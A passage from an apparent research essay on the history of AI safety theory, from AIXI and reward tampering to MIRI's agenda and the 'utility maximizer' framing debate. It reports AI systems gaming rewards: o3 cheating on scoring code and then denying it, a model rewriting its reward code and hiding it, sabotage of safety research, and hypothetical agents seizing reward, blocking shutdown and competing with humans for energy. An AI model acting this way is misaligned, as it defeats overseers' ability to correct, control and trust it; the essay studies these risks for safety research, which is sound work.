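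Leike, Legg and Amodei worked on a 2018 follow-up that combined human comparisons with demonstrations in Atari games. OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2019 it trained them to continue text in a given style and to summarize, and by 2022 it was training them to follow instructions, which led directly to ChatGPT. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard step in training chatbots. It has had far more practical influence than any other safety research from Hutter's circle, though it owes little to AIXI's mathematics.

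### Tampering with the reward

Everitt and Hutter's more theoretical paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), separates the reward a judge gives from the reward the agent sees. For example, the judge might give −1 for a lost chess game while a doctored sensor shows the agent 1. They proposed an agent that treats the reward it sees as evidence about what the judge values, not as the thing to maximize, and is not allowed to take actions that would corrupt this evidence.

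Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divided the problem in two. An agent can either change the function that computes its reward or feed that function false information. An agent using a delusion box does the second, as does a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and appears to have arrived without moving.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter give a fairly simple remedy for the first kind of tampering. They call it current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Suppose the vacuum cleaner could edit a file so that each gram of dust earned 10 points instead of 1. An ordinary reward maximizer that expects to collect 20 grams tomorrow edits the file, because it would then get 200 points instead of 20. Under current-RF optimization, the agent scores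 tomorrow's 20 grams using today's file. It gets 20 points either way, so it gains nothing by editing the file.

But suppose the owner wants to edit the file so that the machine earns points for being quiet. Under the current file, a quiet machine that collects 5 grams scores only 5, so the agent has a reason to protect the file from its owner. One solution is an agent that plans as though its reward function will never change, even when it will. Orseau and Armstrong wanted much the same indifference toward interruptions. Everitt returned to the subject with Eric Langlois. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified*, a summary of their work, notes that some standard learning algorithms already ignore the possibility that someone will override them.

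Using today's file to judge the future doesn't protect against false information, because that file would also give points for dust that isn't there. In 2011, Hibbard proposed that an agent should calculate its utility from its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Such an agent gains nothing from covering its sensor if it knows the sensor is covered. This works only if the model is accurate and someone can find the part of it that represents dust, which is hard when the model is a neural network.

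### Would an advanced agent seize its reward?

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent already knew about the delusion box. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Hutter and his own supervisor, Michael Osborne, on how an agent would find out about such a box and what it would do next. They published this work in 2022 as "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward".

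In their main example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which gives the agent a strong reason to control what the camera sees from then on. Cohen and Hutter think this would be fatal for people, as they explain in an article for The Decoder. The agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would compete with people for all available energy.

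The argument depends on six assumptions. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through most of them and described cases where they might fail.

| The agent | Where this might fail |
|---|---|
| thinks of explanations for its reward at least as well as people do | A narrow task that needs no such thinking |
| plans rationally and sees the value of a test | A pessimistic agent that asks a human before trying anything new |
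| has no strong bias toward the explanation its designers intended | A chess program, for which "I win, I get reward" is far simpler |
| can test the explanations cheaply | A program that can only move chess pieces |
| has some way to gain enough power | An agent sealed in a room, with no stake in what happens afterward |
| would beat people in a contest for that power | An agent not much more capable than people |

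The assumption about bias relies most heavily on the older theory. AIXI gives shorter explanations more weight, and an agent that already has a detailed model of cameras and computers needs only a few more bits to describe a reward that comes from the camera. Nobody knows how to calculate the weight a real network would give each explanation.

In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the safety researcher Alex Turner had questioned the assumption that a trained agent pursues reward. During training, reward changes a network's weights, strengthening whatever computation led to the reward. This process doesn't require the trained network to represent reward or pursue it. The interviewers put this to Cohen with the example of a breeder who always picks the best dog from a litter. The dogs get better at the task, though none of them ever learns that the breeder is selecting.

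*Reward Function Design* adds a more technical reason. Many agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value and receive the real reward only after carrying it out. The vacuum cleaner learned its estimates in corridors and kitchens. It has never tried covering the sensor, so its estimate for that plan may be badly wrong, and it could easily rate the plan as worthless.

Cohen replied that some tasks can't be learned in advance. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns points in each one, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. He also expects better training methods to close the gap between an agent's learned values and the actual reward by testing the agent on imagined situations it has never met.

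His answer is convincing for an agent that has to discover its goals, but less so for a network that has learned many useful habits and can apply them to new tasks without considering where its reward comes from. Which of these a large model resembles more closely depends on how it was trained, and can't be determined from the theory.

### Imitation as the safer route

Cohen and Hutter don't think all advanced AI is dangerous in this way. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that systems that only predict what a human would do probably don't pose an existential risk. No human has ever taken control of the whole world, so a system that did so would be imitating humans very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

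*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that can ask its human demonstrator what to do. It proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting, there is a limit on how likely it can become with the imitator acting, even though the imitator's questions quickly become rare.

Most of the 2025 paper answers six objections. One is that a network trained to imitate people might develop an internal planner with its own aims, which would imitate faithfully until training ended. Cohen and Hutter reply that, during training, such a planner could do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, and they argue that training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

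The simple argument also has a gap. Although no human has taken over the world, we can't tell from history what people would do with the abilities of a superintelligent machine, because no one has had them. The argument is strongest for an imitator whose abilities stay close to human ones.

Developers first train today's chatbots to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues apply Solomonoff's way of weighing hypotheses to this training method. They show that the penalty can be unreliable if the predictor works like a Bayesian one. Such a predictor leaves some probability for very odd behavior in situations it has never seen, because its data don't settle what a person would do there. Suppose it gives an odd first step a chance of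 one in a thousand. Taking that step for certain adds about 10 bits to the penalty, once. If the predictor then gives a high probability to the odd pattern continuing, the remaining steps add almost nothing.

### What trained models do

Some of these predictions can now be tested, because companies have models that can find and read the code that scores them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. Once, when asked to speed up a program, it searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned that. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought o3 might have cheated more on the research tasks because they let it see how it would be scored. METR asked o3 ten times afterward whether it had done what the user wanted, and it answered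 no every time.

This looks a lot like the agent with the piece of paper, but METR's score was not o3's reward, because nobody was training the model during the test. o3 may have been pursuing high scores as a goal, or it may have been repeating behavior that had been rewarded in training.

Anthropic researchers had come closer to actual reward tampering in a 2024 experiment. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could win by flattery or small deceptions, then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, without being trained to, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not been trained on those tasks never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. So a trained network can do what Ring and Orseau described, though this one did it very rarely.

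Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, supports Turner's side. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind used to train Claude also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehavior fell by at least 75%. Both models earned their reward in the same way, so if training had simply turned them into reward maximizers, a sentence in the instructions should have made much less difference.

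When people supply the reward, a model can corrupt it more subtly, by influencing their judgment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery worked on the people who supplied the ratings, without the model tampering with its reward function.

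### DeepMind's current approach

Legg, Everitt and Turner all co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main statement on the subject. It assumes that AGI will come from roughly today's methods, possibly by 2030, and that AI can surpass human ability, as Legg had argued in his thesis. It traces misalignment to two sources, both familiar from the older work. In specification gaming, the system exploits a flaw in its reward, as in the boat race. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that fits the training data but is wrong in new situations.

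The plan has two lines of defense. The first is to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge answers that are too difficult for them to check alone. The second is to monitor and restrict the model in case that training has failed, as a company would an employee it doesn't fully trust. Neither depends on a theorem about ideal agents, and the second works the same way whether a misbehaving model is pursuing reward or something else.

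One technique from the same laboratory does follow the theory's logic. Cohen had argued that an agent that maximizes only near-term reward has little to gain from seizing control of its reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximize only the reward for each single step, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. They tested this in a gridworld where a camera ends the episode once it detects a box going into a hole. A conventionally trained agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could push in more boxes than its designers wanted. The agent trained on single-step rewards pushed in one box and didn't block the camera.

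## What did the Singularity Institute do with the same theory?

Hutter's students treated AIXI as an ideal to approximate or repair, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues at SIAI studied it mainly for its faults. They chose it because hardly any other design for a superintelligent agent was precise enough to criticize properly. In his 2012 essay *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky described a Friendly AI specialist as someone who can read AIXI's equation and see that the agent would try to take control of its reward channel and might drop an anvil on its own head.

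Ring and Orseau had made the point about rewards formally a year earlier, with their delusion box. Yudkowsky added that Hutter had realized, after talking to people from SIAI, that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions. He did warn in his 2005 book that a very intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. But he also suggested that AIXI would probably not hack its own reward if doing so threatened its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs.

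The anvil was SIAI's more distinctive criticism, and it led to a good deal of research.

### The anvil

AIXI evaluates a plan by assuming that, whatever happens in the environment, it will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle, with a complete and accurate memory. If the robot vacuum cleaner ran a scaled-down AIXI, it could learn that a wet motor turns slowly, or that the picture goes dark when somebody covers the camera. But it would have no hypothesis in which a falling anvil disrupts its own calculation.

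*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Rob Bensinger worked for MIRI and drew partly on Yudkowsky's ideas. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reads the agent's own transistors. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume that its future actions follow from intact memories. It might even smash its camera to get a clearer view if it had noticed that the lens gets dirty.

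Xia then proposes training the agent by having a person lower its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil or goes near a cliff. After eight lessons, a good predictor should recognize the ninth danger. Bensinger replies that the agent would be learning what its trainers consider dangerous, so it would ignore any danger it expected them to miss. It might also suspect that there was a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out. And it would notice that the punishments came only when somebody's hand was near the button, which would give it a reason to try the cliff when nobody was around.

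AIXI can predict something a little like death, because some programs in its mixture stop producing output, but Bensinger didn't think this was enough. A person can picture the world carrying on without them, whereas a program that halts represents the end of everything. AIXI also can't learn from experience when the output will stop, since it has only made observations while the output continued.

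Several readers thought the argument would apply to any learner, not only AIXI. One said that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake if their parents hadn't been watching. An AIXI researcher made a similar point, that no learner knows an act is harmful until it has learned that, whether or not it understands its own workings. Another reader imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different cities. After losing one machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act in that city, and could work out what losing all of them would mean.

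The example of several machines is a good objection because it shows how AIXI could get evidence about its own destruction a piece at a time, though it doesn't cover damage to the memory the machines share. Bensinger was right about what the equation can express, but it is less clear that a machine approximating AIXI would have to behave so foolishly.

### Agents that reason about themselves

AIXI's position outside the world causes problems even when it is in no physical danger. Suppose two identical vacuum cleaners, both running AIXI, can each either share a charger or grab it. Each earns 3 points if both share and 1 point if both grab. If only one grabs, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. AIXI treats the other machine as part of the environment, with a choice that doesn't depend on its own, so grabbing always looks better by 1 or 2 points. Both machines grab, and each earns 1. An agent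 that knew the other machine was doing the same calculation would know that they must choose alike, so it would share and earn 3.

This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Yudkowsky was already using it to argue against AIXI on a mailing list in 2003. SIAI went on to study decision theories in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a calculation that may be running in several places. In early 2011, its research fellows were working on one of these, updateless decision theory, among other topics.

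SIAI also expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code. In February 2011, Jasen Murray and others at SIAI told Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that one of their main questions was how such a system could keep a constant overall goal. AIXI didn't help answer this because nothing can rewrite it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was more relevant, because it changes its own program whenever it can prove that the change will raise its expected utility. But Yudkowsky (2004) pointed out in a mailing-list reply that many useful changes only *probably* help, and said he knew of no formal system for proving things about expected utility.

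Proofs face a deeper difficulty that MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove the successor safe, and the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. The agent then has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the agent can prove this about a successor that uses weaker axioms, but not about one that uses the same axioms. If each generation has to use weaker axioms than the one before, later generations may eventually be able to prove very little.

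In October 2013, Yudkowsky said he didn't think the obstacle would necessarily matter for a real AI. He and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, were discussing strategy with Karnofsky and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky later ran, Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but had still assumed that MIRI considered it a real, if minor, obstacle.

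AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to guess how a calculation will come out. A real machine reasoning about a program as complicated as itself often has to, and researchers call this problem logical uncertainty. In work that came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano developed a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It avoids the usual paradoxes by giving up infinite precision. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published an algorithm, the logical inductor, that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

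MIRI rejected Hutter's agent but kept his way of working. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he wanted to know how to solve the problem with infinite computing power before trying to approximate the solution. He thought it would be foolish to build a theorem prover without knowing how an ideal one would work.

### What researchers have since proved

In MIRI's own repair of AIXI, from 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor gave the agent and the programs in its mixture access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction because it can answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program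 outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. An agent with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had shown in 2016 that a program could approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but with no limit on how long this takes. Wyeth and Hutter say the serious weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would reason about improving itself.

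Their own paper is about a simpler repair, which people had usually assumed would fail but hadn't proved would fail. Ordinary AIXI is like somebody playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. "Joint AIXI" predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence produced by one program, so its past actions count as evidence about the world. If the vacuum cleaner has turned left at every corner, programs that predict left turns gain weight, even if they are worse at predicting dust.

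Wyeth and Hutter tested this on about the simplest environment there is, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. If that rule takes 10 bits to describe, ordinary AIXI's mixture always gives the rewards a total probability of at least about 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the rewards falls toward zero, so it never fully learns the rule.

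No computer could produce such a sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter allowed for such sequences because an AIXI-like agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they couldn't rule out that its actions would look like an adversary's. They also found that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. The agent can then learn any deterministic environment that a computer could run, but nobody knows whether this works when the environment involves chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that joint AIXI's interaction with an ordinary environment may fall outside everything the agent considers possible.

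These theorems show that putting an agent inside its own model is difficult, but none of them covers the anvil scenario. Eleven years after Bensinger's dialogue, the formal results were still much narrower than the criticism that inspired them.

### The demand for proof

SIAI wanted mathematical guarantees about an AI's goals before anyone built it, and this requirement alone would have ruled out the neural networks of the time. Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, attacked the requirement in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). SIAI had helped pay for his AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of SIAI's director of research. After he blogged about his work in 2010, readers influenced by SIAI told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was practically the same as killing everyone.

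Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the stronger claim that it very probably would unless somebody first had a provably safe design. As he reconstructed the argument, a mind picked at random is unlikely to be friendly, human values are so fragile that an approximate copy isn't good enough, and an AI at a certain level will improve itself too suddenly for people to stop it. He found the first premise fairly plausible and doubted the rest. He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding the argument clearly laid out.

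He also doubted that such a proof was possible, because it would depend on today's physics, which might be wrong, and because people can't define "friendly" precisely enough to prove anything about it. And he suspected that any intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation. He preferred to build artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide what to do next.

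In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser took up much the same objections, though they weren't answering Goertzel. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about how the AI reasons, above all when it modifies itself, because a small error there could permanently change its purpose. He didn't expect to prove theorems about the outside world. Muehlhauser compared the approach to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. The approach largely answers the objection about physics, but not the difficulty of defining "friendly". Yudkowsky hoped an AI could work out what people value from a more abstract specification, but nobody had written one.

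His objection to relying on experiments was that a superintelligent system would face choices no earlier version had faced. He would trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one if the conditions stayed the same, but the step to superintelligence would change them. Nate Soares of MIRI agreed in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that making AI safe would be much easier with a real AGI to study, but added that having one would also make it much easier to destroy the world.

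SIAI's wish for provable goal stability draws on the utility-maximizer picture more than its other stated reasons do, because the system must have a goal to preserve. But goal stability doesn't require a utility function in the strict sense. In his 2004 message, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a Friendly AI must use a utility function, because a system that captures what people want has to represent people, who don't obey the axioms of expected utility.

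### Opacity, and networks that had "lost"

Yudkowsky's objections to learning from examples go back at least to 2006. In a chapter on AI risk, he used a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Bill Hibbard wanted to train AI to value human happiness, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained on smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

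Hibbard called this contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk*, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) responded on a mailing list that the problem was general to supervised learning and reinforcement, and that a different algorithm wouldn't automatically avoid it.

Yudkowsky gave Hibbard a better answer seven years later, in the conversation with Karnofsky. Suppose an AI has made people happy 10,000 times by making them smile. It then becomes able to produce smiling faces directly, and does that instead. The AI always knew the difference between a face and a smiley, but its programmers were wrong about which one it was pursuing because they couldn't look inside it and see. Yudkowsky thought that the world corrects a system's false beliefs, since a machine that expects things to fall upward soon stops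 working, but that nothing similar corrects its values.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. Amodei thought it strange that a system would understand in such detail what makes people smile and yet have such a crude goal. He also expected that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail for ordinary reasons first. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but he saw no reason why an unsafe AI would fail to work.

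Amodei said their disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how hard it would be to see what an AI was thinking and how much effort people would put into finding out. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had always looked for methods that work and tried to understand them afterward. He said Friendly AI would be much easier than he expected if transparency turned out to be easy.

The opacity argument doesn't depend on treating an AI as a utility maximizer. Yudkowsky had suggested to the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a bank's neural network might turn down Black applicants without being told anyone's race, by using something correlated with it. Such a network only scores applications, and it does harm because nobody can see how it reaches its scores. The smiles example does depend on the utility-maximizer view, because the danger there is a system that keeps pursuing its goal by new means.

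Yudkowsky revealed his opinion of neural networks almost by accident. He remembered when people had liked them *because* nobody understood them, and said, "They’re still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around. A deep network had won the ImageNet contest a year earlier. Yudkowsky then made an exception for deep belief networks because, he said, researchers could look at the categories these were forming. Legg had picked out the same networks in 2009.

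The remark suggests that Yudkowsky wasn't following the field closely. It has nothing to do with utility functions, and someone who knew better could correct it quickly, as Steinhardt did. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put a learned statistical vision system into a Friendly AI, provided that it only formed beliefs and people understood the algorithm. He was frightened of a learned system that decided how to modify itself.

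### Adding safety afterward

Muehlhauser told the meeting that the quickest way to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI avoided machine learning even though he, as its director, thought it might well succeed. His concern was that it might produce something nobody could make safe. Yudkowsky said he knew of no technique that could turn a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. He might reuse individual pieces of such a system, but he didn't believe anyone could make the whole system safe by adding something to it afterwards.

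Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it. Building it in from the start would take less technical work, he thought, but much more persuasion, because MIRI would have to get whoever builds AGI to adopt its design.

Part of MIRI's case is ordinary engineering. Muehlhauser pointed out that people who write autopilot software choose a different structure from people who just want something that works, and this makes sense whether or not an autopilot maximizes anything. Yudkowsky's deeper reason does depend on picturing AI as a maximizer. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay switched on and to mislead people who might interfere. Blocking these behaviors one at a time seemed to him like whack-a-mole with a hundred moles.

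He illustrated this with an AI that stacks red blocks. Steinhardt proposed having it build the highest stack it can, on condition that it shuts down whenever a certain light comes on. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would put its hand in the way if it saw someone reaching for the light's switch. Steinhardt agreed, but he didn't think anyone could solve this yet, because researchers first needed a sensible way to describe an AI inside its environment. He saw this as the problem behind both the anvil and the off switch, and mentioned AIXI's inability to locate itself in the universe as part of it.

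Steinhardt also suspected that the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an AI would be a utility maximizer. Yudkowsky said that a dangerous AI could start out as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into something with goals and beliefs. Steinhardt and Amodei both disagreed. Yudkowsky's prediction matters here because it made the picture of AI as a utility maximizer apply to neural networks as well. Today's networks aren't maximizers, but that is little reassurance if any powerful enough system becomes one.

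### Fear of speeding up AGI

SIAI had another reason to stay out of practical work. Its representatives told Karnofsky in 2011 that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could "work directly against our mission", which was to see a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. Karnofsky suggested that SIAI prove its abilities on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation. Neural networks transformed both fields within about five years, so those projects might have taught SIAI a great deal about the technology it was missing. They might also have helped to advance that technology, which SIAI feared.

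Muehlhauser raised the same worry in 2013, when he said that somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build AGI. Yudkowsky estimated that 90% of the work on Friendly AI was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. Soares extended the argument to neural networks in 2023. He expected that anyone who understood how a network works would find ways to make it more capable before finding ways to make it safe. One reader replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who worked out how to steer an aircraft while building better gliders.

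This fear doesn't depend on picturing AGI as a utility maximizer, because anyone who thinks AGI would be dangerous has some reason to avoid hastening it. Legg thought so too, but he expected other people to build AGI anyway.

### The 2016 agenda

In May 2016, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, MIRI announced a research program on machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, about half of its research team, planned to spend most of the next year on it. That summer, they and Yudkowsky set out the program in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which covers eight topics. They assumed that the first very capable AIs might resemble the systems of the day and asked how to make those AIs safe.

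| Topic | What it would mean for the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | It asks when its training fits more than one rule. |
| Robust human imitation | It cleans the way a trusted person would. |
| Informed oversight | Its owner can check how it reached a decision. |
| Generalizable environmental goals | It wants clean floors, not high sensor readings. |
| Conservative concepts | It sticks to typical examples of a clean floor. |
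| Impact measures | It avoids large side effects. |
| Mild optimization | It cleans well without going to extremes. |
| Averting instrumental incentives | It has no reason to guard its off switch. |

Several of these are old worries about AIXI, restated for systems that learn from data. The last two make most sense if the system is something like a maximizer, so MIRI still pictured AI that way when it began working on machine learning. Its work remained mostly theoretical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and his coauthors published the same summer, discusses some of the same issues but suggests experiments for nearly every problem it raises.

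Within about a year, Taylor and LaVictoire were leaving MIRI, Critch was going on leave to another institute, and MIRI shelved the agenda. The other half of the team had kept working on logic and decision theory. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it still feared that the results could speed up AGI.

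## What exactly does the framing claim say, and can one counterexample refute it?

MIRI pictured a future AI as a utility maximizer, and it had a research program on machine learning for only about one of its first eighteen years. We would expect this if the framing claim were true, but the two facts alone don't show that the picture caused the neglect. The strength of the claim also matters, because the critics most often associated with the framing claim were mostly arguing for something else.

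### Who makes the claim

In *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*, Turner complains that "bad habits have held back clear thinking" among people who work on AI alignment. He mostly means habits of language. He borrows from a 1976 essay by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who mocked programmers for calling a program's main loop "understand" and then believing that the program understood something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it. Turner thinks words like "reward", "utility" and "agent" mislead people in much the same way. "Reward", for example, sounds like something a network wants. He also finds it odd that people worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what these are, and then treat their own confusion as a research topic. He doesn't say that any of this stopped people from studying neural networks.

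Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, objects to the picture on engineering grounds. He argues that nobody could write down a fixed utility function for a complicated real-world goal, so a real AGI will have to learn one. This is a prediction about AGI, and it doesn't explain why anyone ignored neural networks in 2005.

Other critics have accused MIRI more directly of betting against neural networks and losing. People at MIRI have accepted this in the sense that Yudkowsky expected other methods to reach milestones such as mastering Go, and that MIRI deliberately looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to make safe. But they didn't blame either of these on the utility-maximizer picture.

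*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* comes closer to a historical explanation. It points out that "agent foundations", the usual name for MIRI's theoretical work on ideal agents, emerged before deep learning and still assumes very little about how real systems work. It argues that such research is probably intractable because it is hard to make a system safe without knowing its details. In this account, the theory is abstract because it began before deep learning, whereas the framing claim is that the theory caused the neglect.

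None of these critics argues that the picture was enough by itself to keep people away from deep learning, and no one seems to have defended this strong form of the claim in print.

### Four versions

| Version | What the picture did to people who held it | Does Legg's career refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | It kept them away from deep learning by itself. | Yes |
| Discouragement | It made them less likely to take up deep learning. | No |
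| Demand for proof | It kept them away only if they also wanted proof of safety. | No |
| Choice of problems | It left their forecasts alone but shaped which safety problems they studied. | No |

The barrier version fails if even one person pictured AI as a maximizer and took up neural networks anyway. Legg's thesis modeled a superintelligent machine as a reward maximizer, and within two years of writing it he had come to expect that neural networks would play a large part in building one. A defender could limit the claim to people whose fear depended on the picture. Legg's fear depended mainly on how capable such a machine would be, so he wouldn't be a counterexample to this narrower claim, but the claim would no longer cover everyone who pictured AI as a maximizer.

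A counterexample to the demand-for-proof version of the claim would have to be someone who held the picture, insisted on proof first, and still worked on neural networks. Legg isn't one, because he never demanded proof and doubted that anyone could provide it in advance. Hassabis isn't one either, because although he hoped to prove things about a nearly finished AGI, he was willing to build most of it beforehand.

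This version has a different weakness. The demand for proof may be enough by itself to keep people away from neural networks. If so, the picture matters only because it leads people to demand proof. At SIAI the picture was partly responsible for that demand, because the institute was interested in provably stable goals.

### Reward and utility

Legg may not have pictured AI as an agent with a utility function that ranks states of the world. The machine in the best-known warnings, which turns everything it can reach into paper clips, is an agent of that kind. Legg's ideal agent instead maximizes a reward that arrives from outside. A robot vacuum cleaner that maximizes reward has to find out what earns it, so it is natural to ask how the robot learns. In the usual story, a vacuum cleaner with a utility function has clean floors as its goal from the moment someone switches it on, so a person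 who imagines AI that way has less reason to be curious about learning.

AIXI ranks histories by their discounted reward, but it doesn't rank the states of the world that produce its percepts. Suppose that in one flat the floor is clean and the dust sensor works, and in another the floor is filthy and a faulty sensor reports the same numbers. AIXI gets the same total discounted reward in both, so it is indifferent between them. An agent that ranks states of the world prefers the clean floor, provided it can tell which flat it is in.

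Millidge explains why the second kind of agent would be hard to build. If the designers define its utility in terms of what its camera sees, a paper clip machine will keep watching its paper clips, because they stop counting when it looks away. The designers could instead define utility in terms of the machine's internal model of the world. But then they would have to know in advance how that model will represent a paper clip, and the definition may stop working when the machine learns something that changes the model. Building such an agent therefore also raises questions about learning.

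Millidge treats AIXI as a standard example of the picture he criticizes, and SIAI used it the same way, so Legg held the picture by the critics' own definition. We could narrow the framing claim to people who imagined a fixed ranking of world states, and Legg would no longer be a counterexample. But the narrower claim fits SIAI less well, because Yudkowsky warned in 2004 against assuming that a Friendly AI must have a utility function.

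### A yardstick or a design

Legg mostly used AIXI as a standard for judging other agents, however they were built. MIRI treated its ideal agents more like drafts of a design, to be corrected and then approximated. Arguably, only the second use would lead people away from neural networks.

This is a good point about how people used the picture, but it doesn't rescue the barrier version. Many defenders of the picture also say that it describes only how a capable agent behaves. Suppose a vacuum cleaner prefers the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the bedroom, and the bedroom to the kitchen. It will drive in circles until its battery is flat. An agent that gets rid of such contradictions behaves more and more as if it had a single ranking, and a neural network could do this as well as any other program. (Millidge doubts that real agents will get all the way there, because working out consistent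 preferences for every situation takes too much computation.)

Understood this way, the picture gives no reason to avoid neural networks. If some people turned it into a design and then avoided neural networks, their decision to use it that way is part of the explanation. Legg didn't use the theory only as a yardstick. In October 2009 he was still showing audiences MC-AIXI, which uses AIXI as a design.

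### Was the theory idle?

Legg's stated reasons for his bet were dopamine experiments, faster hardware and progress in machine learning. Perhaps AIXI had nothing to do with it.

The picture may have discouraged Legg from using neural networks, while a year among neuroscientists encouraged him more strongly to use them. His writing doesn't rule this out, but nothing in it suggests that he had to overcome any reluctance. If it did happen, the discouragement version could still be true. The barrier version would still fail in his case, because it says that the picture keeps people out, and it didn't keep him out.

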